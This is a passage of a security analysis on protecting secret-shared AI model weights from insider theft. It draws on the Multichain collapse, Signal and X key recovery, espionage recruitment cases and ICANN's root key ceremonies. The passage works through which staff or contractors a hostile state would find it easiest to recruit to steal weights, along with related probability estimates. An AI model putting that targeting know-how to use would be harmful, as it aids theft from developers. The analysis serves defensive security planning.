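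Multichain's node servers all depended on its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, because they ran in his personal cloud account, according to The Block. Chinese police detained him on 21 May 2023 and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested* reports that the team then found its own access keys to the servers no longer worked. Users complained that their transfers weren't arriving, but the team didn't tell them about the arrest, later citing local law as the reason.

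On 4 June, Multichain's engineers fixed the fault using information from Zhaojun's home computer. Blockworks' *Multichain* says that his family used this information to get into the cloud account and gave the engineers limited access for the repair. So at least one more person could now get into the account that controlled every node, and possibly whoever had the seized devices could too.

On 6 or 7 July, someone emptied many of the bridge's wallets. Zhaojun's sister found a record of a login to the cloud account from an internet address in Kunming, in south-west China. Two days later, she moved a further $220 million of users' assets into her own wallets. The team said she was trying to protect the assets. Police detained her on 13 July. Multichain shut down the next day and had to ask the domain company GoDaddy to take down its website because it lacked the access to do so itself.

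DL News estimated the July loss at $125 million, and Blockworks estimated it at more than $130 million. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators, extending freeze on stolen* later put it at $210 million. By autumn 2025, liquidators in Singapore were still trying to recover the money and had persuaded a New York court to keep stolen funds frozen.

Nobody has established who took the funds. Multichain did not say whether the police or an outsider had moved them. Blockworks first blames Zhaojun and his sister, but later in the article reports that she discovered the transfers and that he had been in custody since May. It also reports that Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, suspected an inside job. Michael Kong, the head of the Fantom Foundation, at first dismissed that idea but later told DL News he couldn't rule it out. The Singapore judge awarded Fantom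 about $2.2 million but made no finding on how the theft happened, because Multichain never defended the case and the facts in his judgment came mostly from Fantom.

Each explanation requires someone to get control of one account, so a model owner has less need to know which is correct. Even if the mathematics of the multi-party computation had been perfect, a hundred nodes in that account would have been no safer than three. An AI company's master account with its cloud providers could create the same weakness, even if each provider holds only one share. Mikko Ohtamaa, a security researcher, told DL News that an audit of the bridge's set-up could easily have found its reliance on a single cloud account or legal entity. He thought future audits should cover who controls the keys as well as the code.

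The case also points to an availability risk, because the owner may lose control of every host at once if the only person with the master credentials is arrested or dies. Giving a second person the same credentials fixes that but lets another employee steal every share.

### Key recovery at Signal and X

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed by Signal, the encrypted messaging service, whose own staff administer the servers but shouldn't be able to read what they protect. When a user loses a phone, a short PIN lets the new phone recover a secret key with the help of servers at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Each cloud uses a different make of enclave, and an attacker has to break all three to get the key.

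The threat model includes a malicious Signal employee, who can start and stop machines and change their software but has no physical access to them. The main defence is in the phone app, which contains a list of the server programs it will accept and breaks off the connection if the enclave reports any other. Servers also refuse to pass data to a server that runs a different program. When Signal moves to a new version of the server program, each phone has to recover its own key and store it again, so Signal runs the old and new services side by side for about 90 days.

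This is cheap for small keys. A test system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, and storing a key took about a third of a second. Connell and colleagues considered spreading control across separate organisations instead, but judged that reliable partners would be hard to find and expensive. The remaining gap is that users have to trust the version of the app Signal releases, though its code is public. Only part of the system was in use at publication. In January 2025 Signal removed a "deprecated" field for it from its server code, so the three-cloud version may not be running today.

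A model owner could borrow the rule about passing on data and have each host's enclave give its share only to servers running the same program. An engineer who pushed malicious code would then get a server with no share on it. But every legitimate software change would also require new shares from the dealer, whose staff would have to handle the complete weights again. Signal avoids this because each phone deals out only its own user's key.

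X, formerly Twitter, also splits users' message keys between servers, using a protocol called Juicebox. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, objected that X seemed to run all the servers itself, in which case having three of them "does relatively little" to protect users from X. An engineering lead at X said the servers were hardware security modules. Juicebox's designer, Nora Trapp, thought two were definitely ordinary software and two others responded too quickly to be the real hardware.

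X concedes in its current *Cryptography primer* that it operates all three key stores, so "isolation alone would not mean much". X now says two of the three are hardware security modules. Since recovering a key takes two shares, every recovery involves at least one module, and the modules are supposed to withhold their shares even from an X administrator. X also says it has documented the ceremony in which it set up the modules, which Green had complained was missing.

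If the documentation is accurate, nearly all of the protection against X's own staff comes from the hardware modules. A model owner that administers all its hosts would also rely on hardware for this protection, but would find these modules harder to use because they store small keys and cannot run a model.

### Keeping the owner's staff away from the weights

An owner could split the model inside an enclave. The program would read the encrypted weights and encrypt each share for its host, so nobody would see the unencrypted weights during the split. This adds little work, because the enclave reads 2 terabytes once, and sending three shares takes about 16 minutes at 200 gigabits per second. But it covers only one row of the table above. Staff who can read a checkpoint don't need to attack the splitting machine, so the owner would have to put training and testing inside enclaves too. Somebody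 also has to check that the splitting program doesn't keep a copy. Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely close the side channels that have let researchers break enclaves.

Destroying the original after the split would leave only the shares. This costs almost nothing in equipment but makes the model easier to lose. If each of three hosts has a 1 percent chance a year of permanently losing its share, an additively shared model has a 3 percent chance of being lost within the year. A two-of-three threshold cuts that to 0.03 percent but makes theft easier. The owner also couldn't fine-tune the model or test it in new ways without rebuilding it, so destroying the original is realistic mainly for a model the owner has finished developing. The owner would also have to find and erase every copy. With 20 copies and a 99 percent chance of erasing each one properly, there is still an 18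 percent chance that at least one survives.

The owner could also give the credentials for each host to different employees. Suppose ten engineers can reach all three hosts. At the recruitment rate used earlier, the chance of losing the model through them in a year is 1 in 1,000. If the owner replaces them with three teams of four, the chance that a state recruits somebody in every team is less than 1 in 10 billion. But if two administrators run the company's login system and can give themselves any credential, the chance of losing the model is about 1 in 5,000. Hiring two more engineers and dividing the credentials has then reduced the risk by a factor of five, which is still worthwhile. An engineer whose code runs on every host can also bypass the division.

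The most thorough remedy is to train under multi-party computation, so that the weights never exist in one place. Liu and colleagues list AI training among the uses that need more speed than current methods can provide. No figure has been published for how long this would take for a frontier model, but a rough estimate is possible. Training changes every weight at every step, so two hosts would have to exchange a new masked value for each weight at each step. For a trillion weights, that is as much traffic as a share refresh, or about five minutes on a 200-gigabit link. Over a run of 100,000 steps, these transfers alone would take just over a year. A hundred parallel links would cut this to under four days, but that excludes the calculations and the preparation of the random triples, which could easily take longer.

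Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server calculate on encrypted data, would avoid most of this traffic. But Liu and colleagues say it takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computing as multi-party computation, or more.

Training on shares would also prevent researchers from inspecting their own model when something went wrong. If they could order the hosts to reveal some of the weights for debugging, a thief among them could do the same. The owner's staff would still supply the training code, and they would still hold the credentials for the hosts unless the owner gave those up.

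### Whether sharing is pointless if the owner can be robbed

Splitting the weights was meant to defend only against the hosts. It doesn't protect the readable copy that the owner keeps, so a sensible thief may target that copy instead. Signal's system has the same limit. Its three clouds can't stop someone who takes over a user's phone, but the system still prevents the clouds from reading millions of users' keys.

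The strength of this reply depends on how many of the owner's staff can read the weights. The table compares a readable model at one host, where 100 people have access, with shares at three hosts that have no staff in common. It uses the earlier recruitment rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year and assumes that the owner's staff can reach the weights in both cases.

| Owner's staff who can read the weights | Yearly chance of theft, one host with a readable copy | Yearly chance of theft, three hosts with shares |
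|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.4% | 9.5% |

Secret-sharing the weights removes about 95 percent of the risk if five of the owner's staff hold every share, but less than 10 percent if a thousand do.

Sharing the weights limits whom a state can target to steal the model. A state that chooses its targets still needs only one person in every case, so the size of the smallest group that can steal the model doesn't reflect this benefit. But that person must now be on the owner's own list, rather than any one of 100 people at a host whom the owner neither hired nor vetted. The owner can shorten that list and watch the people on it far more closely than it can watch a host's night shift.

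Secret sharing can also lengthen the list, because somebody has to load and maintain three sets of servers. If an owner with five trusted people hires ten more engineers who can each reach every share, its yearly risk rises from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, still far below the 1 percent with a readable copy at one host. For an owner with a thousand people on its list, removing half of them would reduce the risk far more than secret sharing would, and would probably cost less.

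## How states recruit insiders, and what one recruit could reach

In the calculations so far, most people with access have the same 1 in 10,000 chance a year of working for a hostile state. But an intelligence service chooses its recruits deliberately. It looks for somebody who can reach what it wants, finds out what that person needs or resents, makes an approach, and then keeps the recruit through money, loyalty, grievance or fear.

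OpenAI trains its staff to notice the early steps of recruitment. In one scenario, Mint reports, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The training also covers offers of money, seduction and eavesdropping in cafes. Staff also learn to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners.

In 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai. According to Newsday, they were accused of arranging a cash dead-drop (money hidden for someone to collect) and helping to recruit members of the US military who seemed open to working for Chinese intelligence. The arrests disrupted a network run by China's Ministry of State Security, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals with Acting as Agents*.

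### One go-between and two Pentagon officials

The case of Tai Shen Kuo shows the whole process. Herbig (2017) describes it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department. Kuo, a Taiwan-born businessman in Louisiana, helped American companies meet Chinese officials. One of his contacts in China, who worked for the government there, began asking him for information about American policy.

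Kuo had no access to secrets, so he looked for friends who did. In the late 1990s he met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at their country club. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo offered him a client, supposedly an academic in Hong Kong, who would pay for opinion papers. Fondren wrote 30 of them by 2008, for $800 to $1,500 each. He had no government job when this began, but in 2001 he took one at the US Pacific Command's Washington office and regained his Top Secret clearance. Some of his later papers included classified material.

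An access table would have missed Fondren at the start, because he couldn't yet reach anything. A state could likewise befriend a repair engineer years before her firm wins a contract with a host.

Kuo met his second source, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, at a party in 2006. Kuo paid for restaurant meals and gambling trips to Las Vegas, and suggested that Bergersen could become a partner in a defence consulting firm in Taiwan. He asked first for public reports, then for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan, an American partner, but it was going to China. Intelligence officers call this a false flag. A host's employee might be similarly deceived into thinking she was helping a rival company or a journalist.

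According to other research that Herbig summarises, the gradual approach works because someone who has accepted a favour feels obliged to return it, and the exchange can grow until the favours include secrets. The recruit may never reach a point where the request is obviously espionage.

China used one go-between, Kuo, for two sources in separate Pentagon offices, Bergersen and Fondren. A state might similarly want one source at each of two hosts. But sharing a go-between made both sources easier to catch. The FBI found Kuo's name in an address book while investigating another Chinese operation. It followed him to Bergersen and later arrested him at Fondren's house, which led it to Fondren. A state could avoid this by giving each source a separate handler, but it would have to find and run more handlers.

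### The records of 209 American spies

Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who began espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 207 whose beginnings the database records, 120 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57 of the other 87, and friends or relatives recruited 29. (The figures don't show who recruited the remaining one.)

An insider who volunteers to help a state can offer only one share if they work just at host A. If they maintain servers at all three hosts, they can offer the whole model, and the state doesn't have to find, assess or approach anybody.

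Recruitment by friends is also a problem for separate hosts. Among Americans who began spying after 1989, friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruits. Engineers who often change employers within the same city probably know people at several hosts. A recruit at one host could therefore approach an old colleague at another, who would be less suspicious of her than of a stranger.

The table below gives the share of people in each period with a particular strong motive, meaning their only motive or their main one.

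| Strong motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wanting to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Coercion is much rarer than spy fiction suggests. Money remains the most common motive, but checking employees' finances would miss many spies, since 68 percent of the most recent group received no payment, including some whom investigators stopped before they had passed anything on. People who spy for money are not always driven by debt. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, later said that he wanted the money because it showed that he "was not a failure". A host that pays its technicians well could still employ someone with that motive.

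In the most recent group, 44 percent of offenders had no current security clearance when they started spying. Some used accomplices or documents kept from an earlier job. Others stole what they wanted. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a company that transcribed testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees. In 1985, two months into the job, he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy and gave more than 40 of them to the Soviet military office in Washington. His employer had lied to government auditors about its procedures. A firm that destroys failed disks for several hosts would put its most junior staff in a similar position.

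### Spies nobody has caught

The database includes only people who were identified, and Herbig says there are undoubtedly others. Those who were caught may also differ from those who weren't. Many volunteers telephoned or walked into foreign embassies, which the FBI is known to watch, and some offered their secrets to an undercover agent. A professional intelligence service that chooses its own recruit can avoid both mistakes.

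This could reverse the finding that most spies volunteer. If investigators caught half of all volunteers but only one in ten recruits, the 39 volunteers and 27 recruits in the most recent group would imply totals of about 78 volunteers and 270 recruits, making recruits more than three-quarters of all spies. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no data to support that ratio.

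The figures also come mostly from cases involving government secrets and cover only American citizens, while AI companies employ many foreign nationals. The database doesn't count people who had access and stayed loyal, so it can't provide a recruitment rate, and the 1 in 10,000 used here remains an assumption.

The data on how long spies last are more useful, though they omit spies who were never caught. Of the 48 people in the most recent group who passed something on, 34 kept going for at least a year and 12 for at least five. Recruits who stay this long weaken the protection from refreshing the shares. Refreshing protects against someone who copied a share and left, but a recruit who is still at host A in June can copy A's June share to match the one a new recruit has just taken from host B.

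Suppose each host has a 1 percent chance a year of acquiring a new spy, as before, and each spy stays for three years. At any moment about 3 percent of hosts then have a spy, and the chance that all three hosts come to have one at the same time is about 1 in 37,000 a year, however often they refresh the shares. The chance was 1 in a million under the earlier assumption that a stolen share was useful only in the year of the theft. The shared engineer, at 1 in 10,000, is still the larger risk, but by a factor of about four instead of a hundred.

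### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

In 2019 American prosecutors accused Saudi Arabia of using two Twitter employees to get information out of the company. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* names the employees as Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third defendant as Ahmed Almutairi. RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo* reports that Almutairi, who ran a social media marketing company, allegedly acted as a go-between. A senior Saudi official allegedly recruited the employees.

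Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors said he looked up the email address and phone number behind a prominent critic's account and received more than $300,000 and an expensive watch. A jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison, according to Mint.

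Alzabarah allegedly took much more data, from over 6,000 accounts. Twitter discovered his unauthorised access in late 2015 and put him on leave, and he quickly left the country with his family. When prosecutors announced the charges, they believed he and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia. Unlike Abouammo, neither man has stood trial on the allegations.

Each employee could look up users' private details from inside the company, so each was useful to the state without the other. A second recruit at host A would give a state a backup but not another share of the weights.

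### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google software engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

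Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account on Google's cloud. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors he could copy Google's technology, with some changes, to make an AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he transferred the documents to his own computer and resigned within two weeks.

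Ding seems to have been more a volunteer than a recruit. The Justice Department's summary doesn't mention an intelligence officer approaching him. He applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme that encourages people to bring their skills to China, and intended to help two organisations that the Chinese government controls. Mint says he gave the material to China, but the Justice Department describes only the copying and his plans for using it.

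The documents he took described Google's chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. He did not take model weights. The documents would help somebody build a data centre, and might help somebody find out where a share sits in memory and which staff can get at it. Two thousand pages is also far less data than an 8-terabyte share, and so easier to take unnoticed.

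### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors say that an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 28 September 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Alfozan had worked at the company since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in the room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

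He is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Neither the complaint nor the later indictment accuses him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

In a court filing quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), prosecutors nevertheless said that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times, these people included the Saudi communications minister, and the recordings ran to more than 160 hours. At least one was of a meeting between OpenAI and another government. The Indian Express reports that a Saudi royal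 tried to hire him for a new AI venture.

Prosecutors also pointed to his travel plans. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports their claim that the engineer's wife and baby left the country on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. The engineer's lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

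By late November the suggestion of espionage looked weaker. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the next hearing they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The conditions include an ankle monitor and a curfew, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

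This may not be a recruitment case. His contacts and the job offer are consistent with a recruitment attempt, but a well-connected Saudi engineer could have both anyway in an industry where his government is investing.

OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A microphone could collect the information a state needs before it recruits anyone, such as which companies host the model, who holds the credentials and which contractor is about to visit, though it couldn't collect a share of the weights. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An owner's internal assistant would also save a recruiter a lot of work if it told any employee which engineers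 can log in to all three hosts.

### Three employees, one contractor or one engineer

None of these cases involves one recruit collecting several secret shares of a model. The access table gives some idea of how a state would choose between the routes.

In an earlier example, every refusal led to a report, but many people who turn down a stranger's odd request probably tell nobody. Suppose that 1 in 5 people accept an approach, 1 in 5 report it, and the other 3 refuse without reporting it. A report reaches every host and ends the campaign. After an unreported refusal, the state can try somebody else with the same access.

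At a host with 100 employees, the state then has an even chance of recruiting someone before anyone reports an approach. To steal a model additively shared among three hosts with separate staffs, it must succeed at all three, and the chance of that is 1 in 8. The last column of the table shows what happens if training raises the share of approached people who report it to 3 in 5, while 1 in 5 still accept.

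| Whom the state recruits | Fewest approaches | Chance of success, 1 in 5 report | Chance of success, 3 in 5 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee at each host | 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| The technician at A and B, and an employee of C | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| The only contractor who serves all three hosts | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of ten owner's engineers who can reach every share | 1 | 50% | 25% |

The owner's engineers are the best target in both columns because there are ten of them. If the first says no and tells nobody, the state can ask the second. The same would be true of a team of ten contractors, but only one contractor serves all three hosts, so a single refusal closes that route. To compare two arrangements, even against a state that chooses its targets, the developer therefore needs to know both the size of the smallest group that can steal the model and how many people could fill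 each place in it.

When few people report approaches, the technician looks like a slightly worse target than two ordinary employees, again because there is only one of her. But the state can raise its chance of success from 12.5 to 17.5 percent by asking her first and turning to separate employees if she refuses without reporting the approach.

Training people to report helps far more when the hosts have separate staff. It cuts the chance of recruiting all three employees by a factor of eight but doesn't change the chance of recruiting the lone contractor, who has to accept the first approach with or without the training. The percentages are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact values, because a campaign that needs three recruits gives people more opportunities to report it.

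The benefit disappears if hosts keep the reports to themselves. Host A may not want a customer, let alone a rival, to know that a foreign state has been talking to its staff. If A deals with the matter privately, the state can keep approaching staff at B and C and try A again a year later. A contract could require every host to tell the developer about any suspected approach within a few days, and the developer could then warn the others. Reporting might embarrass the hosts, but it would cost them very little money.

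Recruits can still be exposed after they agree to help. In the most recent group in Herbig's study, 71 percent of those who passed something on lasted at least a year. If three recruits each had that chance independently, the chance that all three would last a year is about 36 percent. A state that recruits people one after another has to keep the first in place while it looks for the third, or at least until the next refresh. It can shorten the wait by preparing all three before any of them copies anything.

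The recruits also have different amounts of work left to do. The three employees must each get 8 terabytes out of a different company without anyone stopping them, and all three shares must come from the same refresh period. The contractor can choose the timing, but if her job is only to repair servers, she may still need the disk keys at every host. An owner's engineer who can read a checkpoint needs no shares and has only one, much smaller file to copy.

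### Counter-intelligence staff at AI companies

AI companies have begun to hire people who used to do this work for governments. *Help wanted*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times from November 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised more explicit counter-intelligence jobs in the last couple of years, according to the hiring tracker Revelio Labs. Most pay between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI was looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic wanted an engineer to track sophisticated adversaries and called itself "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for them.

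Both companies also have former senior intelligence officials as advisers or directors. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity director sit on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, has gone further by setting up an intelligence centre. It was also advertising for an officer in Taiwan, with at least ten years of counter-intelligence experience, to look for insider threats. ASML's largest customer, TSMC, makes its chips there, so the officer would be near where ASML's machines are used. A model owner could likewise assign an investigator to its hosts.

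The job advertisements are evidence that companies take the threat seriously, but not that the new staff have stopped anyone. The new staff's work may also not cover executives. Aernout Reijmer, a former ASML security chief, guessed that 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a spy befriending an executive. An executive who can order an engineer to hand over credentials has more access than a table of logins would show.

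Most of these jobs protect the developer's own employees, which is the right place to start because an owner's engineer can take so much. But the technician at A and B and the vendor engineer at B and C work for other companies, and a stranger could befriend either of them at a playground without the developer's investigators hearing about it. Giving everyone in the access table the same briefing and a phone number would take an afternoon for each host, provided the developer can get their names.

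## Separate custodians, divided duties and key ceremonies

Briefing staff makes it riskier for a state to recruit them, but a developer can also arrange the work so that one recruit isn't enough. Three rules do this, and people often confuse them.

Separation of duties gives the steps of one task to different people so that, for example, whoever orders goods can't also authorise the payment. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, defines two-person control as meaning that nobody can get at an asset alone. Split knowledge gives each person only part of a secret.

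| Rule | Example for split weights | What it stops | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | The engineer who writes the serving code can't install it | One person making a harmful change alone | Two friends, or one person who changes jobs |
| Two-person control | Nobody opens a server without a second person there | A technician alone with the machine | A partner who can't follow the work, or threats against both |
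| Split knowledge | Each host holds one share | Anyone who has only one share | One person who can reach enough shares |

Secret sharing is a very strong form of split knowledge, but it splits knowledge only between machines. The other two rules are ways to keep the people as separate as the shares.

### Custodians who report to the same manager

Companies that process card payments often protect the keys that encrypt customers' PINs by splitting each key into parts and giving each part to a different employee, called a custodian. The PCI Security Standards Council sets out the card industry's rules for this in *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021). Under Requirement 25-1.4, as reproduced in SECURITM's *PIN Security Requirements*, custodians who together hold enough parts to form a key "must not directly report to the same individual". A manager and her direct reports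 also can't together hold enough parts to form a key. Auditors check this by comparing the list of custodians with the organisation chart.

The stated aim is to keep custodians free from undue influence, but a manager they share decides their pay, their shifts and who covers for them on holiday. She could ask one custodian for his part of the key, citing an audit, and another for hers, citing a system move. Each request would look routine, and neither custodian would know about the other request, so the manager could obtain the key even if both were honest.

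In the earlier example of three teams of four engineers, each with credentials for one host, the yearly chance that a state recruits somebody in every team was less than 1 in 10 billion. If one manager runs all three teams and can get whatever she asks for, the chance is 1 in 10,000, because the state needs to recruit only her. Even if the chance that all three teams would comply is just 1 in 100, the risk is more than ten thousand times higher than it would be without a shared manager.

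For a key in three parts, the rule requires only that two of the custodians have different managers, so one manager can still supervise the custodians of two parts. It also covers only direct reports, and every reporting line in a company eventually reaches the chief executive. Companies too small to comply can instead train custodians not to give their parts to their managers and have them sign an agreement. A small GPU cloud would probably ask for this exception.

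The same requirement covers staff who move. A person may not become custodian of a key part if that part and the ones they held before would be enough to form the key. For split weights, this would bar an engineer who had access to A's share from working on B's. A developer could relax the ban after a share refresh, an option payment companies don't have with a fixed set of key parts.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

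A browser uses the domain name system (DNS) to find which computer to contact for a web address. Digital signatures let the browser's lookup service detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts with one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for this key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the company Verisign holds a second key, which signs the root's everyday records, and ICANN's key signs only the keys. This division lets ICANN's key, the more valuable of the two, stay locked up most of the time.

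Every three months, ICANN takes out the key-signing key (KSK) for the DNS root zone at a ceremony in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. The key is inside a hardware security module. Two designated people, one of them the ceremony administrator, have to open the room together, according to RIPE NCC (2020). The room has two safes, one for the modules and a laptop, and the other for deposit boxes holding the smart cards that activate the modules. In the original design, which *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) describes, a different person holds the combination to each safe.

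Seven outside custodians each have a metal key to one deposit box and take the key home between ceremonies. Three of the seven must take part in a ceremony under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the part of ICANN's work that includes managing the root. They must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or Verisign. They insert their cards one at a time, and enough of them must stay while the module is active. The module then signs enough material for three months, and staff put the equipment back in sealed, numbered bags.

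Witnesses also attend the ceremonies, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) lists internal, external and staff witnesses among the roles. ICANN streams the ceremonies online, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs. Anyone can therefore compare what people did with the script.

The ceremony needs half a dozen or more people, but most of those with inside roles probably share an employer. The organisation that runs the key is an ICANN affiliate that uses ICANN's buildings and staff, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). The outside custodians stop a senior ICANN manager from ordering staff to hold an unrecorded ceremony. A model owner has the same problem with its own deployment teams, and could solve it the same way, by giving a necessary part of the task to people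 it doesn't employ.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, staff were replacing the safes' locks before the 40th ceremony when one lock failed and the safe wouldn't open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault posed no threat to the contents. A locksmith then spent two days drilling into the safe. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the custodians, says that drilling is the manufacturer's method for such failures and that the instructions are readily available. Three custodians could stay on, and the ceremony took place on 15 February, three days late.

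The delay did not harm the DNS. ICANN had time to spare, and Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, pointed out that it had a complete replica facility in Culpeper. But the repair also showed that a safe only delays entry, since an outside contractor drilled it open without the combination. His work was slow, loud and expected, so there is good reason to think an intruder doing the same would be caught, but the locksmith still belongs in the access table.

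Two months later the custodians couldn't travel because of the pandemic. ICANN considered using three custodians' credentials in their absence, either by having them send in their keys or by drilling their deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN's board approved contingency plans on 16 April, although its resolution noted that ICANN deliberately disperses the trusted roles as a security measure (ICANN, 2020). Four custodians sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who were to act as their surrogates at the ceremony on 23 April, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

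For that ceremony, one organisation's employees held enough keys to activate the module. The cards had been in ICANN's safe all along, and the policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card. Outside custodians can refuse to take part and raise the alarm, but they can't physically stop ICANN's staff from getting to the cards if the staff act together. The key's main protection against such a group is the likelihood that somebody would notice.

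ICANN was open about what it was doing and had a strong reason. Its *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* later warned that being unable to use the key would ultimately cause a catastrophic failure of the DNS. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN also planned to produce nine months of signatures at once instead of three, which reduced the need for further exceptions. The key management policy's change log shows that ICANN revised the policy on 7 April, about two weeks before the ceremony, to cover cases where staff make extra signatures, but didn't add rules for storing them until November.

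A developer would find exceptions harder to avoid than ICANN does, because ICANN can make signatures months ahead, while a model can't answer users' questions before they ask them. If loading a share takes three custodians and one is ill, the model may be down until somebody makes an exception. The developer should therefore decide in advance who can stand in for whom, and make sure that no substitute gets access to two hosts.

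### One landlord for both of ICANN's sites

ICANN's two sites are on opposite sides of the United States, but they may have the same landlord. An auditor's report for the year to November 2023, published by ICANN, refers to a single outside organisation that provides data-centre housing. The previous year's report also describes one organisation, which provided colocation and managed services. Equinix is a plausible landlord because it bought a campus of four data centres from Verizon in Culpeper, where ICANN has one of its sites, but that doesn't prove ICANN rents there.

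Even if there is one landlord, its technicians still have to get past ICANN's own barriers. ICANN controls entry to the inner room, which has the two-person door, the safes and their seismic sensors. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) also covers monitoring, entry records, bag inspections and equipment maintenance. A landlord's technician is therefore much less dangerous than one who can open a tenant's cage alone. The landlord still matters, because the auditors' opinion for 2023 depends partly on the landlord's controls working too.

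A shared landlord also matters less for the root key than for secret shares. Each ICANN site has everything needed to use the key, because the second site is a backup for the first. A thief needs to defeat only one site, regardless of who owns the other. With additive shares in two buildings, a thief needs both, so a common landlord removes protection that the developer was counting on. A developer that can't avoid a shared landlord could copy ICANN and have each host build its own locked room, with its own cameras and entry rules. If the two rooms had different staff, the landlord's technicians would control little beyond power and cooling.

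### Robberies that defeated two-person control

Vaults with two keyholders have failed when thieves targeted both. Pedersen describes the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. Gangs took over the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, and threatened their families. The next day both men went to work with their vault keys, waited until everyone else had left, and let in the robbers, who took £26.5 million.

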